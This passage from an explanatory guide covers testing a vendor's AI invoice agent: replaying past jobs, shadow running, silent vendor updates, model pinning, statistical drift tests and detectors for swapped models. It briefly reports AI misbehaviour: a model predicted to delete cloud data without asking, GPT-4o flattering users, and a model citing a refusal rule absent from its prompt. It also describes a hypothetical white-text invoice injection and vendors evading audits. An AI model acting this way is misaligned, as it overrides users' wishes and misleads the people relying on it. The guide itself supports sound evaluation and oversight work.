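That later simulation also predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that users would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI found a similar increase when it monitored its employees' real use of the model. More recently, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's employees use its agents differently from its customers, so the rates may not apply outside the company.

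The record of the original job is less useful when the new agent takes different steps. If the old agent looked up an order by its number and the new one searches by supplier, the record may not contain the answer, and the simulator has to invent one. The wholesaler can mostly avoid this problem by restoring a copy of its ledger for the agent to query. It then has to simulate only the responses of outside parties, such as the bank and its suppliers.

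A cheaper method is to change only the model and give it the tool outputs recorded during the original job. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes this for past investigations of technical faults, with a fixed set of 50 cases that a company could rerun after each change of model. This method needs no live tool calls, but it shows only how the new model interprets information that the old one collected.

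Before using replay software, a tester should check which parts of the system it replaces. The default mode of *NovaFabric* (2026) takes the model's responses from a log but still sends tool calls to the live environment. Without a separate safeguard, replaying a closed invoice in that mode could pay it again.

Old records also can't show how a customer or supplier would have answered a new question. Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026), in *Screen Before You Serve*, used simulated customers and tools to test customer service agents at the digital bank Nubank. Some of the researchers work for the company that sells the simulator. They compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones for each of four versions of an agent, and the versions' simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.74. With only four versions, two unrelated sets of scores would correlate that strongly about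 one time in eight.

The simulated customers also wrote too much. The customer wrote 50 words or fewer in 89 per cent of real conversations, but in only 22 per cent of simulated ones. Even so, the simulation correctly identified the best and worst versions. Nubank uses it to decide which agents to try on real customers. In two live trials, agents chosen this way raised the share of customers who finished without asking for a person by 4.9 and 8.8 percentage points. The simulation couldn't test delays or faults in the bank's own systems, because it replaced the tools that act on those systems.

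### Replaying a few hundred closed jobs

Even with hundreds of thousands of conversations, OpenAI doesn't expect to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A few hundred closed invoices can't reveal rare failures, but they can show how often the agent makes common mistakes. OpenAI had to rely on a model's judgement of each reply, whereas by the time a job is closed, the wholesaler usually knows whether the invoice was genuine, whether the supplier complained and whether anyone had to correct the payment.

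Known outcomes can still mislead, because a mistake that nobody noticed looks like correct work. The wholesaler also knows only what followed from the clerk's decision. If the clerk paid an invoice immediately and the agent would have questioned it, the file doesn't show what the supplier would have said.

Some jobs may be missing from the log. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a log leaves out requests people never made because the old system was slow, and tasks staff diverted by hand. It may also leave out difficult jobs that went to another team. If the finance director has always dealt with the largest supplier personally, its invoices may be missing from the clerks' records, and replaying those records will make the agent's job look easier than it is.

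The wholesaler should write down its forecast before live work begins. Suppose the agent fails on 12 of 400 replayed invoices, or 3 per cent. A clerk later checks 300 live invoices by the same rules and finds 20 mistakes instead of the expected nine. A gap that large would occur by chance only about one time in fifty. The wholesaler can then replay those 300 invoices. If the agent again fails on about 20, the replay is probably realistic and the live invoices are harder than the old ones. If it fails on about nine, something about the replay is making the work easier.

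### Running the agent alongside a clerk

In shadow running, the agent receives live jobs at the same time as the people or software already handling them, but its decisions have no effect. *SECUREVENT* (2026) recommends this as a first stage for security monitoring, in which staff compare the model's alerts with reports of real incidents. At the wholesaler, a clerk would process each new invoice as usual while the agent sent its proposed payment to the dummy bank. The clerk shouldn't see the agent's answer first, because she might copy its mistakes.

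The agent then gets the current mix of invoices, including kinds that nobody thought to test, and nobody has to reconstruct an old ledger. Running it on 4,000 invoices a month would cost $2,000. If the agent is wrong on 5 per cent of invoices and the clerks on 1 per cent, and never on the same ones, they will disagree about 240 invoices. Spending ten minutes checking each of these would add $1,600. The wholesaler should also check some invoices on which they agree, because both could miss a good forgery.

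Shadow running is slow, since a month of it gives only one run per invoice. It also can't show how the agent's actions would affect later work. If the agent emails a supplier with a question, the email isn't delivered, and the next day's ledger contains the clerk's payments, not the agent's. The wholesaler could shadow-run the agent for a month, then replay each invoice on which the agent and the clerk disagreed several times to find out whether the agent's mistakes are consistent.

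### Privacy

Records of old jobs contain other people's information. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and removed identifying details before the analysis. The wholesaler should check whether its contracts and the law allow it to send old invoices to the agent's vendor for testing.

Removing personal details can also distort the test. OpenAI suspects in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) that this step led its grader to report fabricated facts where there were none, possibly more often for one model than for another. Similarly, in an invoice test, if the wholesaler replaces a supplier's account number on the invoice but not in the ledger, a genuine invoice will look like fraud, so the wholesaler needs to make the same replacement everywhere the number appears.

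### Testing without private records

Outside auditors rarely have access to a company's past conversations. Williams and colleagues tested WildChat as a public substitute. It contains conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. They replayed 100,000 of them with each of three newer models. The resulting forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9 per cent of comparisons, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

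Auditors usually can't read a model's full reasoning. When the researchers hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error for deceptive and similar behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

WildChat is much less useful for judging agents because it consists mostly of short chats. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report errors about 37 times as large for the six behaviours most relevant to agents as for the others. So a buyer with no past jobs of its own can't rely on public chats to predict how an invoice agent will behave.

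Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model as the judge. They acknowledge that the judge may have favoured OpenAI's models. A second judge produced almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model. The main deployment simulation results have a similar weakness, since OpenAI owns the models, the graders and the private conversations, and outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

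## How vendors change an agent after it has been tested

Replays and shadow running measure the agent as it is when they are run, and the vendor may change it a week later. In the wholesaler's example, such a change lowered the success rate by two percentage points, or 80 more mistakes a month.

### What can change behind one name

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) distinguishes changes to the model, changes to the system around it, and differences between the ways people access it, such as a chatbot and an API (the interface through which other software calls a model). The table applies this list to the invoice agent and adds the scaffold. The effects shown are invented.

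| Part | Possible change | Possible effect on the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers set by training) | The developer trains the model further | It reads smudged totals better but pays more readily without a purchase order |
| Numerical precision | The host stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory | It misreads a digit slightly more often |
| System prompt | The vendor asks for shorter answers | Its notes to clerks omit the reason for withholding a payment |
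| Filters | The developer blocks more text about dangerous chemicals | It refuses invoices from a pesticide supplier |
| Routing | Requests that look simple go to a smaller model | It overlooks a changed account number on a short invoice |
| Reasoning budget | The model reasons for less time before acting | It makes more mistakes on invoices that cover several orders |
| Tools | The supplier search returns 10 results instead of 50 | It fails to find the right supplier |
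| Retrieval (the search that supplies documents to the model) | The vendor rebuilds the index | It applies last year's approval rules |
| Scaffold | The loop stops after 20 steps instead of 40 | It leaves long jobs unfinished |

Many models are available from several hosts, and the host also affects behaviour. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter to GPT-5 by default, which OpenAI's own API does not. Together AI discloses the numerical precision at which it serves the open model gpt-oss-120b, while Groq, which also hosts it, does not. The post *The name is not the model* compared two routes to one model and found that refusals differed. On one route, the model justified about one refusal in ten by citing a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that was absent from the logged prompt, which it never did on the other. A customer can't tell whether the model invented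 the rule or the host inserted it.

An agent could also change without anyone editing it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* discusses continual learning, in which a model updates itself as it serves users. The wholesaler would then have no fixed version to test. An agent with a memory already has a milder form of this problem, since what it stored while processing May's invoices can affect what it does in June.

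### Aliases and snapshots

Software requests a model by name. A snapshot identifier, such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, refers to one fixed version, while the model's developer can point an alias, such as `gpt-5`, at new versions. If a vendor builds its agent on an alias, the agent gets a new model whenever the developer does this, even if the vendor hasn't changed its code.

Such changes can be frequent. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has offered a model under the name `deepseek-chat` since May 2024, and Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases behind that name in nineteen months. DeepSeek listed them in its public release notes, but the wholesaler would have had to know that its vendor's agent ran on `deepseek-chat` and then read them.

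A buyer can't reliably tell from the form of a model's name whether it is an alias or refers to a fixed snapshot. Abraham and Bucknall give `claude-sonnet-4-6` as an example of an alias, but they also explain that Anthropic's undated names have referred to fixed snapshots since the Claude 4.6 generation. The buyer therefore has to look up each name in the developer's documentation.

Pinning means choosing a snapshot instead of an alias. At best, it prevents changes to the items in the first row or two of the table above. The vendor can still rewrite the system prompt, replace a tool or shorten the loop, and any of these can change how the agent handles an invoice.

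### Changes that vendors have explained

Anthropic's Claude Code went through three such changes in the spring of 2026.

| In effect | Change | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Medium reasoning effort by default instead of high | Shorter waits | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| 26 March to 10 April | Deletion of old reasoning when a user resumed a session after an hour | Faster resumption | A bug repeated the deletion at every turn, and the agent became forgetful and repetitive |
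| 16 to 20 April | A prompt limiting text to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final responses | Less verbose output | Quality fell by 3 per cent |

Willison (2026) points out that all three problems were in the scaffold, not in the models. Anthropic said that its API was unaffected, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. A developer who called Opus 4.6 directly would have noticed nothing, but anyone who used the same model in Claude Code throughout experienced at least two of the changes. None of the three was in effect between 10 and 16 April, so a buyer who tested the agent that week would have measured a version that lasted six days.

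The vendor's own tests did not catch the problems in time. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic tested the word limits internally for weeks and saw no decline. The 3 per cent drop appeared only in broader comparisons the company ran after users complained. If the wholesaler's success rate fell by three percentage points, it would have 120 more mistakes a month. Anthropic also says that it had trouble distinguishing the first complaints from normal variation in feedback, and that neither staff use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems at first. A vendor's assurance that an update passed its tests is therefore limited evidence of how well the agent will do the buyer's own work.

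Anthropic made the changes to reasoning effort and the prompt deliberately but misjudged their effects. OpenAI made a similar error in April 2025 when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with them too readily.

Other changes are accidental. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently made Claude's answers worse between August and early September that year. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose poorer responses too often.

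Users began to complain in early August, about six weeks before Anthropic published its explanation. The bugs were hard to trace because each caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, according to a company statement quoted by InfoQ (2025). Anthropic added Opus 3 to its list of affected models as late as 12 September, according to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). The company also denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand or server load. Customers cannot check this, because a deliberate reduction in quality and a routing bug can look the same from outside.

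Deliberate changes that vendors don't announce are the hardest to document. The best-known early study is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, which first appeared in 2023. Abraham and Bucknall cite it as evidence that commercial models can change substantially, often without explicit notice to users, but the models it examined are long out of date. The vendors' later postmortems are more useful to a buyer because they give causes and dates, though they cover only the changes that vendors found and chose to explain.

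### What an agent's card reveals

An agent's Agent2Agent card would be a natural place to record such changes. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires each card to include the agent's version, such as "1.0.0". Its definition of that field includes no rule about which changes require a new number, so a vendor could replace the model without changing the version.

The card has no field for the underlying model. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for developers, lists the same fields, and the software company Storyteq tells developers not to expect tools, permissions or model choice in the card. A vendor can name the model in the free-text description or in an extension, the protocol's mechanism for adding information, but it doesn't have to.

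A client also has no standard way to ask for an older version of an agent. Each request carries a version number, but it gives the version of the protocol, not of the agent. The vendor could offer each version of its agent at a separate address, so that a buyer could keep using the one it had tested.

Vendors can sign their cards cryptographically, but the specification doesn't require it. The shortened card in Google Cloud's *AgentCard* keeps the version but has no field for signatures. A valid signature proves that nobody altered the card after the holder of the key signed it. As Ghumare explains, the client must still decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key. The signature covers the card but not the software that answers requests, so if a vendor signs an accurate card and then switches models, the signature remains valid.

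The wholesaler can still have a program fetch the card every day and compare it with the previous one. If the version number is new, the wholesaler has good reason to ask the vendor what has changed, but an unchanged number is no evidence that the agent is the same.

### Whether outsiders can identify the model

Model developers publish more about their models than most vendors publish about their agents. Abraham and Bucknall built the Silent Updates Scorecard to find out whether a customer could use that information to identify the model it was getting. They applied its 29 questions to nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They relied on public documents and ordinary API access, and used archived web pages to see what the companies had disclosed up to a year earlier. They put four more questions to seven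 hosts.

| What the model provider does | Providers |
|---|---|
| Includes a version or date in its model names | 9 of 9 |
| Keeps a public changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documents snapshots that a customer can pin | 5 of 9 |
| Lists which snapshot each alias currently points to | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated for safety | 1 of 9 |
| Lets an outsider match the served model to its published evaluation | 0 of 9 |

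The average score was 16.4 points out of 37. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8. Changelogs mostly covered new models and prices. Only three or four providers (the paper gives both numbers) documented changes in how existing versions behaved, and only two flagged changes relevant to safety.

Most of the providers publish safety tests but don't link the results to the exact version they sell. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for example, gives detailed results for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`. API customers can request `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, but the report doesn't specify which dated snapshot produced the results. Anthropic comes closest, because its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the company tested the final released snapshot. However, some of the report's results for dangerous abilities are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

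When a provider's server labels each response with a snapshot's name, the customer has to trust the label. No public mechanism shows that the weights, system prompt and filters behind that name match those in the safety report. A buyer learns even less about the API by trying a model in a chat window, because none of the seven providers that run a chatbot discloses which snapshot the chatbot uses.

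Abraham and Bucknall argue that the gap is not technically necessary, and their best evidence is the host Replicate. It identifies each deployed version by a content hash, a short string calculated from the files. Changing a single character in the files produces a different hash, and old versions remain available under their own hashes. A tester can record the hash with the test results and later request exactly that version. This protects very well against a moved alias or an unannounced update, but less well against a dishonest host, because the customer never sees the files and relies on Replicate to run the ones that the hash identifies. A hash of the model's files would also not cover a scaffold that another company runs elsewhere.

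One person assigned all the scores. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported them but did not score the providers independently, so nobody knows how often two raters would agree. Some of the counts depend on judgement. For example, Abraham and Bucknall describe Anthropic's credit for naming its snapshot as partial, and a stricter rater might have given none. The zero in the last row is more reliable, because they searched specifically for counterexamples to every question on which all the providers had failed. The scores measure only what companies disclose, so a provider with a low score may change its models less often than one with a high score.

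*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, reached the same conclusion from the documents of 13 providers (seven developers and six hosts). None had published enough to connect a safety evaluation to the system that customers use. Four small experiments in the study also found that a model's behaviour could vary with the type of response, the service that ran the model, the language of the request and the date.

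The last of these experiments ran for 30 days with deterministic settings, which should give the same output each time. A difference between two days might come from an update or from the way the server batches requests. According to the study, its results don't establish what caused the variations. The experiments therefore show that the date of a test can matter, but not how often providers silently replace a model.

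### Terms that restrict testing

Customers can test for changes that vendors don't disclose, but Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way. Cohere's terms explicitly rule out use of the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against using the service to compete with them. Among the hosts, Together AI also prohibits benchmarking.

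The figure of six counts terms that could be interpreted as a ban along with direct bans, which probably overstates the risk for an ordinary buyer. Abraham and Bucknall give one example of enforcement. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause about competing products, and press reports mentioned benchmarking as one of the concerns. But OpenAI sells rival models, whereas the wholesaler only wants to know whether it can trust the agent with its invoices.

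Researchers who publish comparisons, and software companies that sell their own agents, have more reason to worry. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith testing for research, auditing or governance, but their example would require a non-commercial purpose, so it might not cover the wholesaler. The wholesaler's simplest protection is a sentence in its contract that permits repeated automated tests. It should also ask whether the vendor's agreement with the model developer allows them, since the tests will use the developer's model too. Publishing the results would need separate permission, which the wholesaler can probably do without.

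### Why vendors update without notice, and what pinning costs

Vendors have reasons to change a product quickly and with little formal notice. Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort because some customers faced very long waits. DeepSeek kept its old model names so that customers' software would keep working after an upgrade. An agent's prompts and tools may change every few days, and customers notified each time would soon stop reading the notices. Abraham and Bucknall add less flattering motives: formal disclosure would raise vendors' costs, expose them to more audits and leave them less freedom.

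Security is the strongest reason for a vendor to change an agent without announcing the details. Suppose a fraudster discovers that a line of white text on an invoice makes the agent approve it. The vendor should change its filter to block the trick for all customers that day, and a detailed announcement could teach other fraudsters the trick before the fix reaches everyone. This justifies withholding the details for a while, but it is a poor reason never to record the date the filter changed.

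A vendor can release an urgent repair without overwriting the version that customers have tested. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a system of filters against attacks on language models. Released versions never change, several run side by side, and a central program sends each customer's requests to the right one. Engineers can release an urgent repair as a new version, try it on copies of live requests, and return to the old version if the new one causes trouble. Customers who stay with the old version, however, remain exposed to the weakness that the repair fixes.

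The wholesaler faces the same trade-off when it pins a model. It keeps the behaviour it tested, including the flaws, and may miss improvements that would have saved its clerks time. It also can't keep using the pinned model forever, because providers retire old snapshots, on dates that may depend on the host. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's hosting service, Bedrock, listed it until 10 September.

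Following an alias also costs money. At the earlier prices, each retest costs $4,500. If the wholesaler had let its agent follow `deepseek-chat` and retested it after each of the nine changes between the ten releases, it would have spent $40,500 in nineteen months, or about $2,100 a month. If it had instead pinned a model and had to replace it once a year, retesting would cost $4,500 a year. The yearly change would probably be larger than any single change to the alias, so more of the tests and prompts might need repair.

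Pinning also avoids a period in which an untested model does the work. When an alias moves overnight, the new model starts paying invoices the next morning, perhaps a week before anyone has finished testing it. With a pinned model, the wholesaler can test the replacement while the old version keeps working, provided the vendor offers both for long enough.

For an agent that can move money, it seems better to pin the model and accept updates to the security filters, as long as the vendor reports each filter update promptly. The contract should also cover the parts that a model snapshot does not fix. The wholesaler could ask for a version number that changes whenever the vendor edits the prompt, tools, retrieval or scaffold, two weeks' notice of planned changes, and access to the old version for a month afterwards. A small customer may not get all of this. Even a large one would get no warning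 from such a clause of a bug like those of August 2025, because a vendor can give notice only of changes it knows about.

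## Detecting a change and deciding when to retest

A buyer who gets no notice of an update has to look for its effects. The simplest way is to keep a fixed set of tasks, rerun them regularly and compare the scores. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a compact set that covers the core of the job and past failures, rerun whenever the model, the prompts, the retrieval ranking or the stock of documents changes. The tester checks the new answers for broken rules, such as a new factual error or a weaker refusal, so they don't have to match the old ones word for word. The wholesaler often won't know that any of these parts has changed, so it also needs to rerun the set on a schedule.

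### How many runs a comparison takes

Suppose an agent used to succeed on 95 per cent of runs, and the tester wants to notice a fall to 90. The tester accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80 per cent chance of catching the fall. Statisticians call the second figure the power of the test. With independent runs and samples of equal size, the number of runs in each sample is about

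n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. Here n = 7.84 × 0.1375/0.0025, or about 430 runs before the suspected change and 430 after it. Detecting a smaller fall takes far more runs.

| Fall in success rate | Runs before, and again after | Extra mistakes in 4,000 invoices |
|---|---|---|
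| 95% to 85% | 140 | 400 |
| 95% to 90% | 430 | 200 |
| 98% to 96% | 1,140 | 80 |
| 98% to 97% | 3,820 | 40 |

Later tests need fewer runs if the first test was large. If the tester already has 5,000 runs, about 290 new ones are enough to notice a fall from 95 to 90 per cent. Rerunning the same invoices also reduces the number needed, as it does when comparing two vendors, but the result covers only those invoices, and the agent may have become worse at others.

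An overall score can also hide a serious decline in one kind of work. If credit notes make up 5 per cent of the test and the agent's success on them falls from 90 to 50 per cent, the overall score drops by only two percentage points. *CASPER* (2026) cites Ma and colleagues, who argued that testers should track groups of similar tasks because a single failed run is weak evidence and an overall score is too coarse. In exploratory tests of several model versions, Chishti's *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that targeted tests in particular risk areas can reveal declines that overall scores miss. However, testing more groups raises the chance of a false alarm. With ten independent groups, each tested at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40 per cent. Testing each group at the 0.5 per cent level reduces that chance to about 5 per cent.

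The tester can count changed decisions instead of failures. *RADE* (2026) defines drift as the probability that two consecutive versions of a system choose different outcomes for the same request, such as answering it or passing it to a person. A changed decision may be an improvement, so it is only a reason to inspect the request. If an agent's results vary from run to run, the tester also needs a baseline for how often two runs of the same version disagree. If the invoice agent passes a certain invoice to a clerk in 10 per cent of runs, two runs will disagree 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 18 per cent of the time.

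### False alarms and sequential tests

A tester who runs such a comparison every day at the 5 per cent level should expect about 18 false alarms a year (365 × 0.05), even if the agent never changes. Staff who investigate a few of these will probably start ignoring the alarms. Lowering the level to 0.27 per cent reduces the expected number to one a year, but nearly doubles the runs needed in each sample, from about 430 to 810.

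Sequential tests use the runs more efficiently because the tester looks at the results as they arrive and stops once they are clear enough. Abraham Wald's version, the sequential probability ratio test, divides the probability of the results at a success rate of 90 per cent by their probability at 95 per cent. Each failure doubles this ratio, because failures are twice as common at 90 per cent, and each success multiplies it by 0.90/0.95, or 0.947. The tester concludes that performance has fallen if the ratio reaches 16 (0.80/0.05), and that it has not if the ratio drops to 0.21 (0.20/0.95). Four failures in a row are enough for the first conclusion, and 29 successes in a row are enough for the second.

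This test takes about 80 runs on average if the success rate is still 95 per cent, and about 92 if it has fallen to 90. A fixed-size test with the same error rates would need about 150, assuming the old rate is known. *AgentAssay* (2026), which adapts Wald's test to agents, claims a saving of 78 per cent, about twice the saving in this example. The saving depends on the size of the change. If the success rate had fallen to 70 per cent, the test would stop after fewer than 20 runs on average. *AgentAssay* also allows a verdict of "inconclusive", useful when the money for testing runs out before the ratio reaches either limit.

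Starting a new sequential test every day would still produce about 18 false alarms a year. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, is better suited to continuous monitoring. In a chart designed to detect the same fall from 95 to 90 per cent, each failure adds 12.8 points to a running total and each success subtracts 1, but the total never goes below zero. Successes cancel out occasional failures, but a lasting rise in failures pushes the total up over time.

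With 100 runs a day and an alarm at 195 points, the average time between false alarms is at least a year. A real fall to 90 per cent sets off the alarm after about five days, by which time the agent has made roughly 33 extra mistakes on live invoices. At 50 cents a run, the daily runs cost $18,250 a year. With 100 runs a week and an alarm at 160 points, the annual cost drops to $2,600, but the alarm takes about four weeks to detect the fall, and the agent makes around 180 extra mistakes in the meantime.

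### Cheaper ways to notice a new model

Rerunning whole jobs costs a lot because an agent takes many steps in each one. If the buyer only wants to know whether the underlying model has changed, a few tokens may be enough.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025; presented at the ICLR conference in 2026) describes a way to detect model changes by sending the single letter "x" and asking for one token in reply. Some APIs also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to the most likely tokens. These values vary slightly between identical requests, so the detector averages them over a batch of requests and measures how far the averages have moved since an earlier batch. It then mixes the two batches and splits them at random many times. If random splits rarely produce a gap as large as the one measured, the model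 has probably changed.

Further training usually shifts all of a model's weights, so its effect shows up even with the letter "x", which has nothing to do with invoices. The method could detect a single step of training on a single example. Its main limitation is that it needs log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, 710 endpoints (models as served by particular hosts) responded, and only 23 per cent of them returned log probabilities.

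The team also monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. At the 5 per cent significance level, hourly testing would produce about 440 false alarms a year for each endpoint, so the researchers instead required a jump of at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average, along with a minimum size. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models. No provider confirmed any of the changes the team asked about. Two did not reply, and two declined to give details, though one, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

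*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a second detector, which needs only the text of the first token. The tester sends short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. On these prompts, two tokens are almost tied as the most likely, so even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie. An unchanged model that picks evenly between two tokens will still give the same one three times in a row in a quarter of checks, so the detector averages over five prompts. All five would give three identical answers by chance only about once in 1,000 checks.

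The researchers found at least one such prompt for 78 per cent of 131 endpoints. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. In one of these, requests for a small Mistral model went to a different, larger model, which the host, Together AI, confirmed in its changelog. The method failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the tester couldn't see the first token.

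### Comparing answers with a known model

Other methods test whether a host is serving the model it advertises by comparing the host's answers with those of a reference copy that the tester trusts. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, collect one answer to each prompt from the host and many from their own copy. They score every answer by how predictable its words are under the reference model, then rank the host's answer among the others. If the models are the same, the host's answer is equally likely to take any rank, so ranks that bunch together across prompts show that the models differ.

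Honest hosts can fail such comparisons because they use different temperatures, repetition penalties or default prompts. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) first adjusts for any shift that affects all the answers, then counts the individual answers to which the reference model still assigns very low probability. In most settings it detected a host that sent a tenth of its requests to a cheaper model, but in one setting it could not. TokenRhythm also adapted the rank-based test, and an older test that compares samples of text, to tolerate the same honest differences. Neither then detected any 10 per cent substitution with 200 requests. These results come from a company testing its rivals' methods, so they need independent confirmation.

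Both the rank-based test and API-TAIL require the tester to run the model itself, which rules out GPT, Claude and Gemini. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by using questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. The questions ask for obscure numerical facts, such as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, and only those that the official model answers consistently, even if wrongly, are kept. Another model will usually give different answers to many of them. The tester counts the mismatches and checks whether there are more than the official model's own inconsistency would explain.

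| Method | What the tester needs | Detection | Cost | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | An API that returns them | AUROC 0.915 on small open models | $0.14 a year, hourly | Depend on the threshold |
| Near-ties for the first token | The first token, at temperature zero | AUROC 0.90 on small open models | $2.20 a year, hourly | Depend on the threshold |
| Count of surprising answers | A copy of the model | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, for 10% substitution | Under $0.16 for 200 requests, plus computing time | At most 6.9% for any of 26 honest endpoints |
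| Questions at the edge of knowledge | Text answers from the official model | 155 of 155 substitutions | Up to $0.67 per audit | 0 of 16, later 0 of 28 |

In the 155 substitutions, the replacement model was always cheaper than the advertised one or in the same price class. A vendor's update is more likely to bring in a stronger model. In 85 other substitutions, the replacement came from a more expensive class, and the questions detected 72 of them. There were no false alarms in 44 trials, but that is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 6.6 per cent.

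The questions can also detect change over time. Fang and colleagues asked 11 endpoints the original questions again after 179 days, and ten still matched. The other, GLM-5, had gone from 4.2 to 16.5 per cent mismatches, an increase very unlikely to be due to chance.

### What the detectors miss

A change in the model may make no difference to the job. One step of training on one example will almost certainly not affect how an agent reads invoices, and Chauvin and colleagues note that their method can't tell a new model from new server software. An alarm is therefore a reason to test the agent's work, not evidence that the work has got worse. Some detectors are designed to ignore small changes. KBF flagged none of nine hosts that served a model at reduced precision, which helps an auditor who doesn't want to accuse an honest host but is less useful to a buyer worried about misread digits.

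Harmful changes can also occur in places the detector doesn't check. A filter that blocks invoices from a pesticide supplier doesn't affect the response to the prompt "x". Cutting a supplier search from 50 results to 10 doesn't change the model. A detector monitoring Anthropic's API would also have missed the three Claude Code problems of spring 2026. Faults that come and go are also hard to catch. According to Chauvin and colleagues, Anthropic's 2025 server bugs affected 16 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak. At that rate, three requests would all have avoided the fault 59 per cent of the time.

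The invoice agent poses a more basic problem. It accepts an invoice and returns a ledger entry, so the wholesaler may have no way to send it a single letter or ask it about boiling points. General agents are easier to question. Fang and colleagues questioned models through Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw and had no false alarms in four set-ups, but they did not test whether the questions would reveal a substitution there. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *AgentProv* that when a model calls a tool, many services discard its text and pass on only the action, so they identify the model from how often it calls each tool.

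The wholesaler can use the same idea on anything it can see, such as how often the agent passes an invoice to a clerk, how long each job takes and how long the agent's notes are. Suppose the agent normally passes on 10 per cent of about 920 invoices a week. The standard error is one percentage point, so a rise to 13 per cent would be unlikely to happen by chance. Checking these figures costs nothing, but a batch of unusual invoices could cause the same rise.

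#### Vendors that treat tests differently

A dishonest vendor could try to recognise test queries and answer them with the advertised model, while using a cheaper one for everything else. Cai, Shi and colleagues describe this in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), along with two other evasions: mixing answers from both models at random, and withholding information such as log probabilities. They also found that text alone can be weak evidence, since classifiers trained to tell a model's text from that of its reduced-precision version did no better than guessing.

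Random mixing is hard to detect when few requests go to the cheaper model. In simulations with two rounds of questions, Fang and colleagues detected it 95 per cent of the time only when the cheaper model handled at least 15 to 55 per cent of requests, depending on the pair of models. They also audited 28 endpoints on six platforms that resell access to models. Seven gave answers inconsistent with the advertised model, though this doesn't show why the answers differ.

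A vendor could easily recognise a fixed set of invoices that arrives on the first of every month. *RADE* recommends testing each update on both a permanent set and a fresh one, and the fresh set would be harder to recognise. The best protection is to have a clerk recheck a random sample of live invoices after the agent has handled them, because the vendor can't know in advance which ones the clerk will choose. At five minutes each, rechecking 430 invoices costs about $1,430, compared with $215 for 430 test runs. A vendor under contract seems much more likely to make an undisclosed update than to evade the tests deliberately, so the wholesaler could spread these rechecks over several months.

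### A retest rule for the invoice agent

Laws and safety policies often require a new evaluation after a "material" or "substantial" change without defining either word. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers with different consequences for the provider.

- A capability trigger applies when scores on a set of benchmarks or refusals on a fixed safety test change by more than a set amount, or when a dangerous new ability appears. The provider must then repeat the full evaluation.
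- A drift trigger applies when answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move beyond a set distance. The provider must update its documentation.
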